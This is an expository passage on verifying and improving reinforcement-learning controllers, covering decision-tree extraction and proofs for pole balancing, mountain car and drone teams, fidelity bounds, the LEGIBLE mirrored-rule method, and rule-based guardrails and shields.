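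A controller is stable if it returns the pole to upright, not just if it keeps the pole from falling. Neither the first tree nor its teacher was stable, despite their perfect scores, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. Bastani and colleagues therefore extracted another tree from a controller computed from the equations of motion. They proved this tree stable by finding a quantity, similar to energy, that keeps shrinking until the pole is at rest. The proof uses an approximation of the physics and covers only starting states within 0.03 of upright rest in every measurement.

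### Proofs over more steps

The ten-step proof for pole balancing is weak evidence of safety. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) used VIPER to extract 21 new pole-balancing trees from a DQN and checked them over 200 steps. Their program starts with a box that contains all starting states and cuts it along the tree's thresholds. It then moves each piece one step using the action the tree assigns to it, and repeats. Because the program rounds each result up to a slightly larger box, a "safe" verdict is a proof, but the program may also label a safe tree "unsafe".

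None of the 21 trees passed the check. For 20 of them, König and colleagues found runs that failed, confirming that those failures were real. The three trees with the highest returns had all passed the check for the first ten steps. One of the three failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, and a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding such a failure.

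Counterexamples can also guide further training. König and colleagues trace each failure back to earlier states and start half of the new training runs from those states. They tested this on trees trained directly with PPO, not on extracted ones. On a mountain car with adjustable force, 53 of 60 attempts produced a tree that provably reaches the flag within 200 steps from every standard starting position. Without the counterexamples, the same procedure succeeded 46 times, so much of the improvement came from training further and checking again. In pole balancing, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 64 to at least 93, but the return fell from 496 to 423.

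Schilling and colleagues used VIPER to extract a nine-node tree for the mountain car task from a DQN, and proved that the car it controls reaches the top within 132 steps. However, König and colleagues point out that earlier mountain car proofs such as this one covered only 15 to 30 percent of the standard starting positions.

Schilling and colleagues also checked a 177-node tree that imitates a network for flying a quadrotor. This took at most 6.5 minutes. Other researchers had already verified the network itself, but that took much longer. They had to divide the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took between 10 and 59 minutes.

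### Drones that exchange messages

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (June 2026) applies verification to larger trees than these. The trees imitate networks trained with a multi-agent version of PPO to control teams of drones, which search a 20 × 20 grid for three targets and send each other short coded messages. In the main experiment, with five drones, each tree has a depth of 15 and about 1,800 internal nodes. The trees match the networks in 97.9 percent of the test states, but only because they use 50 hand-designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target. With the drones' raw observations as inputs, the match rate was 78.2 percent.

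The program PRISM then calculated the probability of various events over a 200-step run. The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five for safety. The table lists those five and the two requirements the trees failed. Its last column comes from 10,000 simulated runs with the original networks.

| Property | Requirement | Trees | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
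| A drone violates the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep a safe distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team becomes deadlocked | At most 2% | 0.8% | – |
| All drones stay in contact | At least 90% | 94.3% | – |
| The team captures all targets | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones take on different roles | At least 75% | 68.8% | – |

These figures are less certain than the toy Pong proof. A model of all five drones together would be too large, so the program checks two at a time and estimates how the others behave from 1,000 recorded runs. It then adds the collision probabilities of all pairs. The sum is a safe upper limit only if each pair's probability is correct, and the paper does not claim that its estimates are at least as high as the true probabilities.

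The paper also miscalculates the worst case. Seven drones form 21 pairs, and an error of 0.08 percentage points for each pair would add 1.68 points to the calculated 0.41 percent, for a total of 2.09 percent. This exceeds the limit of 1 percent, though the paper concludes that the total stays well below it.

### From the tree to the network

A proof about a tree does not extend to the network that the tree imitates, so it protects users only if the tree itself is used as the controller. McCarthy and colleagues, for example, extracted from a DQN the rule of turning whenever there is lava ahead. A controller that follows this rule will provably never step into lava, but the DQN sometimes did.

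High fidelity does not close this gap. The drone paper derives a limit for the network's risk:

network's risk ≤ tree's risk + Hε

Here H is the number of steps and ε is the share of states in which the two disagree. For collisions, this gives 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. To guarantee a risk below 1 percent, the trees would need a fidelity of more than 99.996 percent. The paper therefore relies on simulations of the networks, shown in the table's last column, where the safety figures differ from the trees' by at most 0.6 percentage points. The agreement is encouraging, but engineers could have run these simulations without any trees.

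There is one exception to the limit. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, convert a network into a tree that selects the same action in every state, so a proof about the tree also holds for the network. Their questions come from the weights instead of recorded choices:

1. For each hidden unit, ask whether its weighted sum is positive.
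2. Skip every question whose answer already follows from earlier ones.
3. Once the state of every unit is known, each output is a linear formula of the inputs. Compare these formulas to find the highest output.

The method suits DQNs because it is designed for networks that choose the action with the highest output. Checking the tree instead of the network was up to 21 times faster for the mountain car and twice as fast for pole balancing. Even for a mountain car network with a single hidden unit, 16 hours was enough to check only 38 steps directly, compared with 64 using the equivalent tree. But the trees grow quickly with the number of inputs and layers, and every node tests a weighted sum, so they help the solver more than a human reader.

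### Finding weaknesses with mirrored rules

Rules can help correct a network without describing all of its behavior. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, present a method called LEGIBLE, which checks whether a network applies what it has learned in one situation to similar ones. The paper appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2025. The method works as follows:

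1. Let the trained DQN perform the task 600 times, and record its choices.
2. Extract rules for when it takes an action and for when it avoids one, which means that the action has the lowest Q-value. Keep only rules that are at least 90 percent accurate and apply in at least 1 percent of cases.
3. Use known symmetries of the task to turn each rule into a set of related rules.
4. Let the DQN perform the task again while a program enforces one of these sets.
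5. If the return rises significantly, record a weakness.

Suppose a DQN drives on a highway, and the extracted rules include "IF a car is close on the left, THEN do not change to the left lane." The mirror image of this rule is "IF a car is close on the right, THEN do not change to the right lane." In the following invented state, a car is close on the right.

| Action | Q-value | With the mirrored rule |
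|---|---|---|
| Change to the left lane | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Keep the lane | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Change to the right lane | 10.2 | Blocked |

The mirrored rule keeps the car in its lane when the network would otherwise steer into the other car. If enforcing the rule raises the average return from, say, 42 to 55, the network probably learned to respond to cars on its left but not on its right, a weakness the rule both reveals and corrects.

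Tappler and colleagues found a real case of this kind in Pac-Man. The DQN had learned not to move north if there was a wall and no food in that direction. For some other directions, it had learned this only under extra conditions, so it sometimes wasted moves pushing against a wall. Enforcing rotated versions of the north rule raised the DQN's return.

They tested the method on six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks, with five DQNs for each. The second and third columns give the share of rule sets that revealed a weakness. The random sets resembled the extracted rules in length and used the same kinds of conditions, but ignored the symmetries. The last three columns give average returns for the DQN alone, for the DQN with the best combination of rules the search found, and for a DQN trained twice as long.

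| Task | Symmetric rules | Random rules | DQN | With rules | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small | 13% | 1% | 1,024 | 1,269 | 1,018 |
| Small, no capsules | 11% | 3% | 451 | 636 | 448 |
| Medium | 8% | 4% | 1,340 | 1,601 | 1,371 |
| Medium, no capsules | 9% | 0% | 841 | 1,050 | 789 |
| Original size | 16% | 0% | 1,591 | 2,014 | 1,552 |
| Original, no capsules | 14% | 3% | 785 | 1,195 | 796 |
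| Highway | 5% | 14% | 41.7 | 110.4 | 68.9 |
| Highway, fast version | 12% | 20% | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Merging | 16% | 24% | 23.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| Intersection | 12% | 0% | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Roundabout | 11% | 6% | 361 | 777 | 499 |

The rules raised the return in every task, and by more than longer training did. The return roughly quadrupled on the fast highway, but the gain at the intersection is small enough to be due to chance. Tappler and colleagues also used returns to choose the rules, so some of the gains may be luck, but most are much larger than the statistical uncertainty.

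The evidence that the symmetries matter is strong for Pac-Man and mixed for driving. In three of the five driving tasks, random rules revealed more weaknesses than mirrored ones. Tappler and colleagues suggest that the networks may have other faults, or that the symmetries may not fit these tasks well. For example, a mirrored overtaking rule would be wrong if the reward favored one lane over the other. These DQNs may also have been so poor that many kinds of interference helped.

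### Extracted rules as guardrails

The combined rules in LEGIBLE act as guardrails. The network stays in control, but a program overrides some of its choices. McCarthy and colleagues propose using their lava rule in the same way, though they did not test this. They would impose the rule either during training or afterward. Imposing it afterward takes less work, but they consider it less safe.

A guardrail is easy to add to a DQN. If there is lava ahead, the program removes "move forward" from the list of allowed actions, and the controller takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value. As long as the program recognizes the lava and another action is available, the controller can't step into the lava, whatever Q-values the network outputs. This guarantee holds when the network itself is in control, and it doesn't depend on how closely the extracted rules match the network. However, it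 covers only the blocked action, and the controller may still get stuck and never reach its goal.

A guardrail can do harm if its rule is wrong. Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci, in *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning*, give the example of a rule that keeps Pac-Man from moving south when a ghost is close on that side. This is usually sensible, but after Pac-Man eats a capsule, he can eat ghosts for 200 points each. Without an exception for capsules, the guardrail would block some of his most valuable moves, even if the network had learned to make them.

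Rules that force an action can do more damage than rules that block one. Enforcing the rules extracted from the memory DQN in the Wumpus World, for example, would make the controller turn endlessly at the entrance. Another of McCarthy and colleagues' rules, "wall on the left: turn right", predicts which way the controller will turn if it turns. As a command, it would turn the controller away from every wall on its left, so the controller could no longer walk along one.

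Rules can also conflict. If the applicable positive rules all select the same action, LEGIBLE forces that action, even if a negative rule blocks it. If they select different actions, LEGIBLE ignores them and applies only the negative rules. If the negative rules block every action, it picks one at random. A random move is tolerable in Pac-Man, but a system that doses patients would need a safe alternative, such as leaving the decision to the doctor.

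Some dangers also require action several steps in advance. A rule that blocks acceleration just before a crash comes too late if the car needed to brake earlier. Shields are a stricter kind of guardrail that engineers derive from a safety requirement instead of the network's behavior. They can account for the need to act early. König and colleagues note that engineers have to prove the shield safe and keep it in place whenever the controller runs. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated shields mainly on small tasks with a limited number of distinct states.

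A guardrail extracted from a network's behavior changes the network's actions only where they depart from its usual behavior. The agreement rate measures how often that happens, but not whether the departures are mistakes. In the lava grid, they clearly were. A dosing network that departs from an extracted rule may also be making a mistake, or it may be responding to a measurement that the rule leaves out. With a simulator, engineers can enforce the rule and see whether the return improves. A hospital can't experiment on patients like this, so a doctor would have to judge each rule before anyone enforced it.
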